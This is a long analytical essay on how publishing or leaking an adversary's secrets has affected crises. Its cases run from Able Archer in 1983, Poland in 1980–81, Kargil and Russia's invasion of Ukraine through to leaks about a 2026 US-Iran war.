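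The Board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It also criticised the 1984 estimates for dismissing evidence that didn't fit and for giving the president one confident forecast when he needed alternatives. That criticism holds even if the forecast was correct. But the Board relied almost entirely on Western records and witnesses, which were evidence of what Americans believed about Soviet fears rather than of what Soviet leaders actually feared.

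Miles used Soviet-bloc archives and interviews, which point to much less alarm. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike. It had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was lost, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mostly with domestic business. Gorbachev, a member, said Able Archer never came to the Politburo's attention. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page. Miles also points out that on 26 September a Soviet warning system had falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer dismissed the alarm and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement, which is hard to explain if it was expecting an attack.

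This case has gaps. Andropov was gravely ill and governed from his sickbed, so the Politburo's minutes may not record the most important conversations. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the advisers he would have summoned are mostly the people who later denied there was a scare. But their denials may be less informative than they seem, because many Soviet officers did not know the exercise by its NATO name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior figure on the General Staff, told Oberdorfer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer. He did remember Autumn Forge, the series it belonged to, as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

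Yesin's testimony also supports both sides. Miles quotes him saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a real strike. In the National Security Archive's published interview, he adds that they could not completely rule out a strike. That seems a reasonable attitude for a missile officer, and it would explain why his forces went on alert without coming close to a launch.

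Miles's argument from timing is weaker. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise's script turned to nuclear weapons, and frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. But in the same article he says the nuclear part began on 7 November. If so, the alert continued for two days after the start of the period when an attack would have been easiest to disguise.

The release of Perroots's memo in 2021 reopened the dispute. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that a heightened alert opposite a major NATO exercise did not prove that war had been close, and that nothing in the memo showed crews loading live nuclear weapons. Both points are fair. He also argued that Perroots changed his mind only years later, because of Gordievsky. The memo contradicts this, since Perroots recalls spending the six months after the exercise raising the alarm with anyone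 cleared to hear it. Miles's reply also does not discuss the report that the 4th Air Army had prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons, which is the most worrying evidence in the memo.

In 2025 the State Department removed the 15 pages containing the memo from its official history, after American courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. The National Security Archive republished them that November, along with a CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact thought a nuclear war would begin. According to the study, the Soviets strongly preferred to strike first if NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons, and the Pershing II had increased that preference. These findings make a Soviet misreading look more dangerous but do not show that one occurred. The CIA's analysts wrote that they did not know how much of the war scare was real fear.

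Soviet leaders were probably wary rather than panicked, and parts of their armed forces took serious precautions. No document shows a Soviet leader preparing to strike first. The greater danger was that units that already had weapons ready would react to an accident or an American counter-alert.

If Miles is right, stolen secrets helped to keep the Soviet side calm. Its officers knew the script and could listen for a real order, so they could watch NATO rehearse a nuclear war and take only limited precautions. If the Board is right, the Soviet Union had the same secrets and still prepared some of its forces for a nuclear attack, so the secrets did much less to calm it. In the Wilson Center's reading, which lies between the two, NATO's plans did not reassure Soviet leaders about its intentions, but the spies never found conclusive evidence that those plans had changed, and the Kremlin did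 not prepare to strike first. This kind of reassurance requires a source that can report again the next day, such as an agent or a listening post, because readers of a single leaked document, even a genuine one, cannot tell from it whether anything has changed since someone copied it.

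## Publishing an adversary's plan in order to stop it

In December 1980, President Carter publicly warned that Soviet forces were massing on Poland's border, hoping that exposure would keep them out. The Soviet Union did not invade. India published Pakistani secrets during a border war in 1999, and Pakistan withdrew its troops. The United States and Britain published Russian secrets before the invasion of Ukraine, which went ahead anyway. These outcomes alone do not show what effect publication had.

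### How exposure can change a decision

Publication can disrupt an attack in four ways. It removes surprise, so the attacker meets forces on alert. It can deny the attacker a pretext, because a staged provocation convinces few people who have been told to expect one. It gives allies time to agree on sanctions before a war starts, rather than arguing about them in its first weeks. And it makes the attacker's generals wonder what else the enemy knows, so they may lose time changing plans and hunting for spies.

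Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values conquering a province at 100 and leaving it alone at 30. It gives a surprise attack an 80 per cent chance of success and expects war losses of 30. The attack is worth 80 per cent of 100, minus 30, which is 50, so the government attacks. If a rival publishes the plan first, the chance of success might fall to 65 per cent and new sanctions might raise the expected losses to 40. The attack would then be worth 25, less than leaving the province alone, and the government should cancel it.

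But if the leader would lose 10 in prestige by backing down in public, cancelling is worth only 20 and the attack is again the better choice. Publication can therefore make a leader more committed to attacking. A private warning avoids most of that loss of prestige, which is a good reason to deliver one first. Publication also fails against a very confident leader. If losing surprise lowers the leader's estimate of the chance of success only to 90 per cent, the attack is still worth 50 after sanctions.

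The publisher also risks being disbelieved and revealing its source to the adversary. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because the most convincing evidence, such as a recording or an agent's report, also reveals the most about the source. If the warning succeeds, the attack never comes and the publisher seems to have been wrong.

### Poland in 1980 and 1981

By late 1980 Solidarity, an independent trade union, had become a mass movement that threatened Communist rule in Poland. Early that December the CIA received a message headed "VERY URGENT!" from Ryszard Kuklinski, a colonel on the Polish General Staff who had been spying for the agency for most of a decade. The message, in the Wilson Center's *Report Warning of Soviet intervention* (1980), describes a plan to let fifteen Soviet divisions, two Czechoslovak and one East German into Poland under the pretext of military exercises.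 It says two Polish officers had endorsed the plan at a meeting with the Soviet General Staff.

On 3 December Carter used the hotline to assure Brezhnev that the United States would not exploit the crisis to change the balance of power in Europe. A State Department *Editorial Note* on Poland records that the White House also issued a public warning about the "unprecedented building of Soviet forces along the Polish border". In a firmer message on 7 December, according to Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising*, an article from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, Carter threatened to freeze relations completely but did not threaten force. He also told NATO that he had evidence of a Soviet decision to intervene in Poland.

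Soviet-bloc archives confirm that the preparations were real. MacEachin, a CIA officer who had worked on the crisis, found in *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980* that the troop movements American agencies detected closely matched what Moscow was planning at the time. The analysts' main mistake was in judging what the Soviet leaders intended. An abstract from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy claims that Moscow never seriously considered invading and that Washington knew it. The claim about Washington is hard to reconcile with what Carter told NATO, though some Americans did doubt the danger. According to Nelson, US Army analysts in Europe dismissed talk of an "imminent" invasion and warned instead, from October 1980, that the Polish government was planning martial law.

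These records do not show that Carter's warnings changed a Soviet decision, and the timing casts some doubt on the idea. Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, and Stanisław Kania, the Polish party leader, later recalled Brezhnev telling him at the meeting that Soviet troops would not go in for the time being. Carter's message of 3 December came early enough to influence that meeting, but the one of 7 December came too late. The best evidence that Western threats mattered comes from a year later. According to the Politburo's minutes for 10 December 1981, Andropov, who still headed the KGB, argued against sending troops even if Solidarity took power, partly because Western countries had already agreed on sanctions that would be a heavy burden. Carter's warnings may have helped to establish the threat of sanctions, but Andropov was discussing a later stage of the crisis, when Reagan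 was president.

By then Washington had stopped issuing warnings. During 1981 Kuklinski sent the CIA detailed plans for martial law, under which Poland's own army would suppress Solidarity. American officials told Pope John Paul II about the plans, hoping he could help prevent martial law. Citing a book by a KGB veteran, *The Kuklinski Files and the Polish Crisis of 1980-1981* (Kramer, 2009) says that a KGB source in the Vatican found out. In early November the KGB told the Polish authorities that the CIA had the plans. Few officers had seen all of them, so Kuklinski asked the CIA to get him out, and it smuggled him and his family to the West. If this account is right, the United States lost its best source in Poland by telling one friendly leader, even though it had published nothing.

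Kuklinski had been out of Poland for about a month when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on the night of 12 December, so protecting him can no longer have been a good reason for silence. MacEachin argues that the Americans stayed silent because their analysts and policymakers did not believe Polish leaders would use their army on such a scale against their own people without a Soviet invasion. They had settled on this view in mid-1980 and interpreted everything afterwards to fit it.

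Jaruzelski later said he knew Washington had the plans and took its silence to mean that it accepted martial law as a lesser evil than a Soviet invasion. This account is self-serving, since it presents the crackdown as a way to prevent an invasion, and MacEachin found that no Soviet force was preparing to intervene when martial law began. But after the loud warnings of 1980, he could easily have mistaken silence for consent. A public warning might have given Solidarity's leaders time to hide, but it might also have brought strikers onto the streets and made the crackdown bloodier.

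### The Kargil tapes

In the spring of 1999, India discovered that armed men had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. Pakistan claimed the men were mujahideen, independent fighters it did not control.

Late that May, Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, discussed the operation by telephone from China with his chief of general staff, Lieutenant General Mohammad Aziz. India's foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, recorded the calls. The Tribune (1999) printed an English translation of two of them, from 26 and 29 May. Aziz said he had told a meeting in the prime minister's office that the fighting was in no danger of getting out of hand, because the army had the militants by the "scruff" of the neck and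 could regulate them whenever it wished. After an Indian helicopter came down, the army had the mujahideen claim responsibility. The generals also agreed that Pakistan's foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, should make no military commitments in his coming talks in India, not even to a ceasefire, because that would let Indian vehicles use the highway below the captured heights.

The calls were strong evidence that the army was running the operation. A Pakistani general who had headed the analysis wing of the country's main intelligence agency later supported this in a book that named Musharraf and Aziz among the planners, according to Oneindia's *Musharraf hid Kargil intrusions from ISI* (2013). The calls were less clear about the role of the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Aziz said he had briefed Sharif earlier but also praised the operation's "total secrecy", and Pakistanis have argued ever since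 about how much Sharif knew and when.

India used that uncertainty by sending a diplomat and an unofficial envoy to Islamabad before it published anything. The envoy delivered a tape and transcript meant for Sharif. NewsMobile dates their arrival to the night of 3 or 4 June and says the envoy described the tape as only a sample. Sharif therefore had about a week to rein in the generals before the tapes became public. India released the transcripts at a press conference on 11 June, the day before the foreign minister's talks. It also gave them to foreign embassies and said it had verified the voices, according to NewsX's *Kargil tape conversation between top Pakistani generals that nailed Pakistan*.

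The release made it much harder for Pakistan to maintain its cover story that the fighters were independent. That story allowed Pakistan to say that it had no power to withdraw them, but foreign governments that had read the transcripts could demand that it do so. On the tape, Aziz was delighted that the United Nations was calling for talks, because Pakistan wanted other countries involved in the Kashmir dispute. The transcripts turned some of that foreign attention against Pakistan. Dawn quotes a Pakistani critic of Musharraf who called the result a huge diplomatic and political loss.

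It is harder to say how much the tapes contributed to the withdrawal. According to a book that Dawn covered in another article, they were a major factor. But Indian troops were also retaking the heights, and on 4 July President Clinton met Sharif in Washington. The Hindustan Times (2024) says Clinton forced Sharif to order the withdrawal. The military losses and American pressure probably mattered more, and the tapes made that pressure easier to apply. Publishing the tapes also did India some harm, because it revealed to Pakistan that India could intercept its generals' calls. The harm may have been limited, because Musharraf had already left China and India published only two of many recorded calls.

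### Israel and Turkey

In *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2023) argue that publishing intelligence can be a form of coercion, like a military threat or a sanction. Publication can threaten an adversary, narrow its options and force it to change its plans, while winning over audiences at home and abroad. Their two cases are campaigns of repeated releases, and the results were mixed.

From 2017, Israel publicised efforts by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, to make precision missiles. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a map of three alleged missile sites near Beirut's airport. The Lebanese government took foreign ambassadors on a tour to refute the claim, and Israel said that Hezbollah had emptied the sites before the tour. Exposing a site could make it useless to Hezbollah without an air strike that might start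 a war. But Hezbollah could move its equipment, and Israel was still exposing parts of the programme in 2019 and 2020.

Turkey's campaign followed the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in his country's consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. Saudi Arabia first insisted that Khashoggi had left the building alive. As Turkish officials fed details to the press, Saudi Arabia admitted that he had died inside, and later that the killing was premeditated. In November President Erdoğan confirmed that recordings existed and that Saudi, American, German, French and British officials had heard them. Turkey also tried to change American policy, with less success. The US Senate blamed the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, but President Trump stood by him, and the prince kept his position.

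Riemer and Sobelman conclude that coercive disclosure may fail, or only partly succeed, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public pressure. This seems right but is hard to use for prediction, because a government may learn how determined its opponent is only after publishing. The Turkish case suggests a more practical rule based on what the disclosure targets. Publication worked best against a specific lie, which the Saudi government had to abandon, and worst against an alliance that Washington valued for other reasons.

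### What Washington and London published about Russia

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives a detailed history of the American disclosures before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It relies on Western sources, many of them interviews with officials who ran the campaign and had reason to think well of it.

In October 2021 President Biden's advisers showed him intercepts, agents' reports and satellite images indicating that Russia was preparing a large attack on several fronts. Biden first tried private warnings. At the end of October he briefed the British, French, German and Italian leaders. In early November he sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell President Putin what the United States knew and what the consequences of an invasion would be. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to invade, and a month later the White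 House began to publish intelligence about the plan.

Officials sent the intelligence agencies the classified material they wanted to release, and the agencies told them which parts they could reveal without exposing how the material had been obtained. Commercial satellite companies and social media users were publishing pictures of the same Russian troops, so outsiders could check some of the officials' claims without seeing any secret source.

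| Date | What the two governments made public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia is planning an offensive on several fronts in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | Correct |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives are in place to stage an attack that Moscow can blame on Ukraine | Staged incidents, including a car bombing, followed in February |
| 20–22 January | Russia is recruiting Ukrainian politicians for a new government in Kyiv | Untested, because Russia failed to take the city |
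| 28 January | Russia is moving blood supplies and field hospitals towards the border | Consistent with the invasion |
| 3 February | Russia plans a fake film of Ukrainian atrocities, with actors as mourners | No such film appeared |
| 11 February | The invasion could begin "any day now" | It began 13 days later |
| 16–17 February | Russia is adding troops, not withdrawing them; Britain publishes a map of likely invasion routes | Correct |

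The disclosures were most reliable about the size and position of Russian forces, which were visible in satellite images. They were also right about the intention to invade, which was much harder to establish. They were less reliable about timing. Biden told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, and when it did not, officials gave vaguer ranges and then stopped naming dates. Nobody can tell whether the warning about the film was accurate, because no film would have appeared if the exposure had made Russia drop the plan or if the intelligence had been wrong.

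American officials were right about Russia's plan to invade Ukraine but badly overestimated how well it would work, which was their biggest error. They told journalists that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly, and many in Washington expected Kyiv to fall within days.

### Who believed the warnings

Britain reached the same conclusion as the United States. Canada and the Baltic states accepted the evidence that Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, presented to NATO in mid-November. French and German officials disagreed because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and the Americans would not show them the raw intelligence. France's generals also thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Putin had better options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. The head of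 Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began.

Ukraine's leaders disagreed about whether Russia would attack. The military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly in November 2021 that it would do so in January or February, but President Zelensky doubted it almost until the invasion. He also had reason to play down the danger even if he believed in it, because publishing an adversary's plan can hurt the intended victim before the adversary does anything. Talk of war was frightening investors and might make people flee, and a full mobilisation could have given Putin an excuse to attack. In January 2022, Zelensky asked Biden to tone down the public warnings.

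On 12 January, six weeks before the invasion, Burns told Zelensky in person that Russia meant to seize the airport at Hostomel, near Kyiv, and fly in troops. The warning was precise and accurate, but it removed only some of the surprise. Ukrainian commanders still expected the main attack in the east and treated the Russian forces north of Kyiv as a diversion. When the invasion came, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1. Ukrainian troops nevertheless stopped Russia from using the airport as planned.

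### Why Russia invaded anyway

The disclosures made public Putin's own intentions, so they could change his decision only by convincing him that the attack would now fail or that its consequences would be too severe. Several things made him harder to convince.

Putin expected a quick victory, and American forecasts that Kyiv would fall are very unlikely to have discouraged him. He had built up financial reserves against sanctions. He expected Europe's need for Russian gas to divide the allies, while Germany was changing its chancellor and France was approaching an election. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, which removed the worst military consequence of invading. Putin resembled the confident leader in the example above, for whom losing surprise makes little difference.

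Burns also judged that Putin thought his opportunity to control Ukraine was closing. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, and publishing the plan did nothing to solve it. Publication may have made the problem worse by prompting the West to send Ukraine more weapons, which gave Russia a reason to attack sooner.

Jones argues that it is unfair to blame the disclosures for failing to deter Russia, because they were a limited instrument and the West had no serious strategy of deterrence for them to support. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but Jones's further claim that the disclosures delayed the invasion is less convincing. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, was convinced that they had. But the shifting dates could also mean that Russia's forces were not ready, that Putin was waiting for the Winter Olympics in Beijing to end, or that the American estimates were wrong.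 Nobody can tell which explanation is right without Russian records.

There is slightly better evidence that the disclosures unsettled Russian officials. American intercepts reportedly showed that Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans made public. American analysts also noticed that many field commanders had not received the war plan and that some troops did not know they were about to fight. Fear of further leaks may have been one reason for this secrecy, though Putin had kept his planning circle small from the start.

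### What the allies gained

The disclosures worked much better as preparation. After a month of briefings in late 2021, the sceptical NATO governments still doubted the intelligence but agreed to plan in case it was right. This modest request succeeded because a government could draft sanctions without believing that an invasion would happen. Several countries agreed on sanctions days before the attack. In early February the United States sent about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland and moved another 1,000 to Romania. Britain had already sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles. Within two days of the invasion, allied governments were increasing their military aid.

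Much of this depended on private briefings, which did not require publishing anything. Publication helped mainly by discrediting Russia's excuses in advance. When Moscow accused Ukraine of provocations in February 2022, journalists had been reading for a month that it would. Few Western governments could then claim that the blame was unclear, as some had when soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014. Without publication, the invasion would probably still have united most of Europe, but the response would have been slower while Kyiv was in most danger.

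It is unknown how many intelligence sources were lost because of the disclosures. No public evidence shows that Russia caught an agent as a result, but neither government would be likely to announce it. Each release also showed Moscow which of its organisations the Americans were watching. Burns later said that such releases could continue "if we make it the exception, not the rule".

The campaign also restored some of the credibility that American and British intelligence had lost over Iraq, because its central prediction came true. But Washington soon began to put that credibility at risk. After the invasion, American officials admitted that some of their public warnings about Russia rested on low-confidence intelligence, and one said that getting ahead of Putin mattered more than having solid evidence. A government that often issues warnings on weak intelligence will find it harder to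 persuade doubtful allies in the next crisis, when it may again be unable to show them its sources.

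## Leaks that governments did not choose

Before the invasion of Ukraine, American and British officials chose which Russian secrets to publish. A government whose own files leak does not have that choice. It often has to respond within hours, and the documents may reveal its doubts rather than its plans. Since 2010, files have leaked from several states that were close to war or already fighting one, but the leaks have caused little fighting.

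### What Arab leaders said about Iran

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, and five newspapers began releasing 251,287 American diplomatic cables. Those about Iran looked the most dangerous, because Israel and the United States were both considering whether to bomb its nuclear sites. In an April 2008 cable, the Saudi ambassador to Washington recalled King Abdullah's frequent appeals to attack Iran and "cut off the head of the snake". In 2009 the king of Bahrain urged an American general to end Iran's nuclear programme by whatever means necessary.

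The cables showed that these rulers wanted the United States to attack Iran, but none of them was offering to do it himself. The dates showed that Washington had heard such appeals for years without acting on them. The Saudi government was also divided, since the same cable records that the foreign minister preferred tougher sanctions. Space War describes another document in which the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, told his French counterpart that Israel could strike Iran without American support but might not succeed. An Iranian official who read all of this might have become angrier with the Saudis but no more afraid of an attack.

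The White House condemned the release on the first day and did not dispute that the cables were real. American officials had already warned more than a dozen governments about the release. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the cables American propaganda and said they would not harm relations with Iran's neighbours. He probably learned little from them about Saudi hostility, and a public quarrel with the Gulf states would have helped Washington isolate Iran. A week later Iranian negotiators met six world powers in Geneva.

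Relations between friendly states suffered more. Ecuador expelled the American ambassador over a cable about police corruption, and the American ambassador to Mexico resigned after cables criticised the country's fight against drug gangs. Gates told reporters that the consequences for American foreign policy would be "fairly modest", which was about right for relations between states.

### A pretext for entering Syria

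On 27 March 2014 an anonymous user posted a recording on YouTube of four senior Turkish officials, including the foreign minister, Ahmet Davutoğlu, and the intelligence chief, Hakan Fidan. They were discussing the tomb of Suleyman Shah, a small piece of Turkish territory inside Syria that Turkish soldiers guarded and jihadists were threatening to attack. Fidan said that if Turkey needed a reason to intervene, he could send four men into Syria to fire missiles at Turkey. Relations with Syria were already tense because Turkey had shot down a Syrian warplane four days earlier.

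Turkey indirectly confirmed within hours that the recorded conversation had taken place. The foreign ministry said somebody had altered parts of the recording, which left some doubt about the worst sentences, but Davutoğlu called the bugging of the meeting an attack on the state, and the authorities blocked YouTube.

Of all the leaks since 2010, this one came closest to exposing a plot against a neighbour. Syria, the threatened state, was already fighting a civil war and was in no position to fight a NATO member too, so it could do little in response. Turkey did not stage an attack. The leak may have helped to prevent one, because after 27 March many people would have suspected Fidan of arranging any rocket that hit Turkey. But the officials had only been discussing options and might never have gone ahead anyway. In February 2015 Turkish troops entered Syria to evacuate the guards and move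 the tomb, and left without a fight.

### German officers and the Taurus missile

Russia itself released the next recording. On 1 March 2024 the editor of the Russian state broadcaster RT published 38 minutes of a video call between the head of the German air force, Ingo Gerhartz, and three other officers. They had held the call on 19 February to prepare a briefing for the defence minister. They discussed whether Ukraine could use Germany's long-range Taurus missile to destroy the bridge linking Russia to occupied Crimea, and thought it might take ten or twenty missiles. They also considered how Germany could help with targeting without becoming a party to the war.

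Germany confirmed the next day that Russia had intercepted the conversation. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, later explained that one officer had joined over an insecure connection from a hotel in Singapore. Russian officials summoned the German ambassador and presented the call as proof that Germany was planning to attack Russia.

Like most contingency planning, the call was poor evidence of what the government intended. The officers were working out what would be possible if the government approved the missiles, which Chancellor Olaf Scholz had publicly refused to do. He kept refusing after the leak. It may have made it harder for him to change his mind, which suited Russia, but he had already given his reasons. The leak also embarrassed Britain, because the officers mentioned British personnel in Ukraine. London had acknowledged a small presence there a few days earlier, so Russia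 learned little from this either.

### The documents on Israel's strike

On 18 October 2024 a Telegram channel sympathetic to Iran published two American intelligence documents about Israel's preparations to attack Iran. Iran had fired about 180 missiles at Israel on 1 October, and Israeli leaders had promised to retaliate. The documents described Israeli aircraft exercises and the handling of air-launched ballistic missiles. American officials confirmed within about two days that the documents were authentic. Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories on 26 October.

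The Times of London, citing an unnamed intelligence source, reported on 24 October that Israel had postponed the strike because of the leak and was changing parts of the plan. This is plausible, since a careful air force would check whether the enemy could now prepare for its weapons. But the documents gave no date for the attack, so nobody outside the Israeli government can measure the delay. Israel also had other reasons to wait, including the arrival of an American missile-defence battery and a visit by the American secretary of state on 22 October. The leak may have delayed the strike by a few days, but it did not stop it, and the attack still appears to have relied on air-launched ballistic missiles, as the documents had suggested.

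Israel had already said it meant to attack Iran, so Iran could not have learned that from the documents. It could have learned something about how Israel planned to attack, which might have helped it save equipment but gave it no new reason to fight.

### When the secret is weakness

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of pages of American intelligence spread from a chat group on Discord, a messaging platform for gamers, to the wider internet. The New York Times reported the leak on 6 April, and within days the Pentagon acknowledged that many of the documents appeared to be genuine. Much of the material concerned Ukraine's military weaknesses. Its main anti-aircraft missiles might run out by early May, and American analysts expected its coming offensive to gain only modest territory. The documents contained little about any American plan to attack.

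This was useful to Russia, which had been trying to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. According to CNN, a source close to President Zelensky said Ukraine had changed some of its military plans because of the leak. Ukraine received its first American Patriot air-defence systems that April, and Russia did not gain control of the air. Russian missile attacks on Kyiv intensified in May, but Russia had been attacking cities for months, and no public evidence ties the change to the documents. Ukraine's offensive began in June and gained little ground, as the analysts had predicted.

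Somebody also altered one of the documents. A version on Russian Telegram channels cut the estimate of Russian dead by more than half and multiplied the Ukrainian figure. This made the set a tainted leak, and governments with something to hide could use the alteration to cast doubt on the rest. South Korea's presidential office dismissed much of the material about its own deliberations as fabricated, and Britain spoke of "a serious level of inaccuracy".

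The leak was particularly uncomfortable for Britain because one document described an encounter over the Black Sea in September 2022 as the near-shootdown of a British spy plane by a Russian fighter. The British defence secretary had told Parliament that the Russian aircraft released a missile because of a technical malfunction. The leak therefore broke the kind of shared silence that Carson describes in the Korean War. Nothing further happened. Both governments had had months to settle on an account they could accept, and a missile that missed is easier to ignore after that much time.

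A leak again exposed the limits of the United States before its war with Iran, when The Washington Post reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had doubts about going to war. President Trump replied that it was "100% incorrect" that Caine opposed a war and that the general thought the United States would win easily. The newspaper's sources contradicted him. The publicity did not restrain Trump, who went to war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The report could have done harm if it had convinced Iran's negotiators that Trump was bluffing, though there is no evidence that it did.

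A ceasefire in April broke down over the summer. On 30 August, The Washington Post's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026) described a classified document called the Secretary of Defense Orders Book, which allocates American forces around the world. Under the 14 August edition, some troops in the Middle East were to stay through September and others into 2027. The commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, along with the navy's top admiral, Daryl Caudle, had formally recorded a "non-concur", meaning they disagreed but would obey. Caudle warned that barely a quarter of the navy's destroyers were ready to deploy. The army and air force agreed to the extension but stressed the risk.

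NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded the same day. He said that publishing assessments from the orders book was a crime, that much of the report was inaccurate and that such objections were standard. Like Turkey in 2014, the Pentagon disputed details of a leak while confirming that the secret existed. Parnell had a fair point about the objections, since commanders always want to keep their ships. However, four formal objections to one policy are more informative than one, and a source told the Post that this set was unusually frank.

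Iran's state broadcaster carried the story that day in Press TV's *Prolonging war on Iran risks US military readiness, homeland defense* (2026). An American army officer complained that the leak had given adversaries intelligence they could use at once, according to 凤凰网's *美军将领警告防长”的机密文件外泄，五角大楼跟美媒撕起来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. American and Iranian forces exchanged fire for the first time in nearly a month as the story came out, according to the same report. The timing does not show that the story caused the clash, and Iran's leaders had decided weeks earlier to put military pressure on the United States. AP's *Iran's leaders show a united front over the war but are divided* (2026) quotes an analyst who said on 1 August that Iran's leaders thought Trump understood only force.

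### Whether exposed doubts embolden or restrain

A leak about weakness can help to end a war or prolong it, depending on whether the exposed state's leader believes it. In a made-up example, A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning. B thinks A would suffer losses worth 10 if the war continued, so it expects A to accept any settlement worth at least 40. Then an assessment leaks in which A's generals estimate those losses at 25, and B lowers its offer to 25. If A's president trusts the generals, A accepts and the war ends on terms that suit B. If the president thinks they are exaggerating and still insists on 40, the war continues, although both sides might have accepted 40 before the leak.

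The orders book fits the second possibility fairly well. It showed what the commanders thought, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had heard their objections and extended the deployments anyway. An Iranian negotiator who used the document to judge how much the United States would tolerate would have mistaken the commanders' view for the government's decision.

Some American commentators hoped the leak would have the opposite effect. In Raw Story's *‘Never in my lifetime’* (2026), the conservative broadcaster Saagar Enjeti said the military seemed to be leaking to keep the United States out of a war, when it usually leaked to push a president into one. By November Trump was more conciliatory. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that he called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks. But his party had just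 done badly in the midterm elections, which gave him a more obvious reason than the leak to want to end an unpopular war. He also kept changing his tone, and PBS News' *With shifting Iran rhetoric following U.S. elections* (2026) describes a region still unsure what he would do next.

Iran probably knew much of this already. It could see how long American ships had been at sea, and newspapers had reported shortages of interceptor missiles for months. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, similarly said China was counting American munitions "every day". The destroyer figure would still have been valuable to an enemy, who could count ships in port by satellite but not easily tell which ones were fit to sail. Earlier in August, The Washington Post (2026) had withheld the same kind of details about ships in Spain after military officials raised security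 concerns.

### Leaks about the negotiations

Two other leaks in 2026 concerned the talks between the United States and Iran. On 28 May the journalist Aída Chávez reported that Israel was privately urging Washington to kill Iran's lead negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, and resume attacks on Iran's oil industry. *CIA contractor accused of leaking US reports on Israel to journalist girlfriend* (Edelson, 2026) recounts her claim that Israel hoped economic damage would cause protests and bring down the government. If her report was accurate, it exposed an ally's wishes rather than an American decision, as the Saudi cables had. A target who knows about a plot can take precautions, and Ghalibaf was still Iran's chief negotiator two months later. Iran could also have used the report as a reason to abandon the talks, but it did not do so at once. AP attributes the later collapse of the ceasefire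 to the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz and to money that Iran had expected but not received.

The second leak came from Iran in June, when a member of parliament revealed what he said were secret letters about the talks from Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian MP leaks Khamenei letters on US deal, sparks legal action* treats the letters as alleged. Supporters and opponents of a deal were both claiming Khamenei's backing, and he had not appeared in public since the strike that killed his father. A genuine letter would have been very useful to American negotiators, who could not otherwise tell which side spoke for him. They also had to consider that the member of parliament wanted to influence the argument in Tehran.

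### Who leaked, and what courts have established

The people connected with these leaks are in widely different legal positions. Governments like to name a culprit quickly, but a person who has been arrested has not necessarily been convicted.

| Leak | Person | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic cables, 2010 | Chelsea Manning, army analyst | A court-martial convicted her in 2013 but acquitted her of aiding the enemy; President Obama commuted her 35-year sentence in 2017 |
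| Discord documents, 2023 | Jack Teixeira, air national guardsman | Pleaded guilty in 2024; 15 years in prison |
| Documents on Israel's strike, 2024 | Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Pleaded guilty in 2025; 37 months in prison |
| CIA reports on Israel and Iran, 2026 | Ian Brinksman, CIA contractor | Facing a charge under the Espionage Act; on bail in late October 2026 |
| Information on Ukraine and Iran, 2025–26 | Brett Sylvia, lieutenant general | Dismissed; no charges by mid-November 2026 |

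The motives in the first three cases differed. Manning wanted Americans to debate their foreign policy. Teixeira was showing off to online friends and does not seem to have wanted any political result, although the documents concerned a war in Europe. A government can therefore mistake a leak for a signal from its rival when nobody intended to send one.

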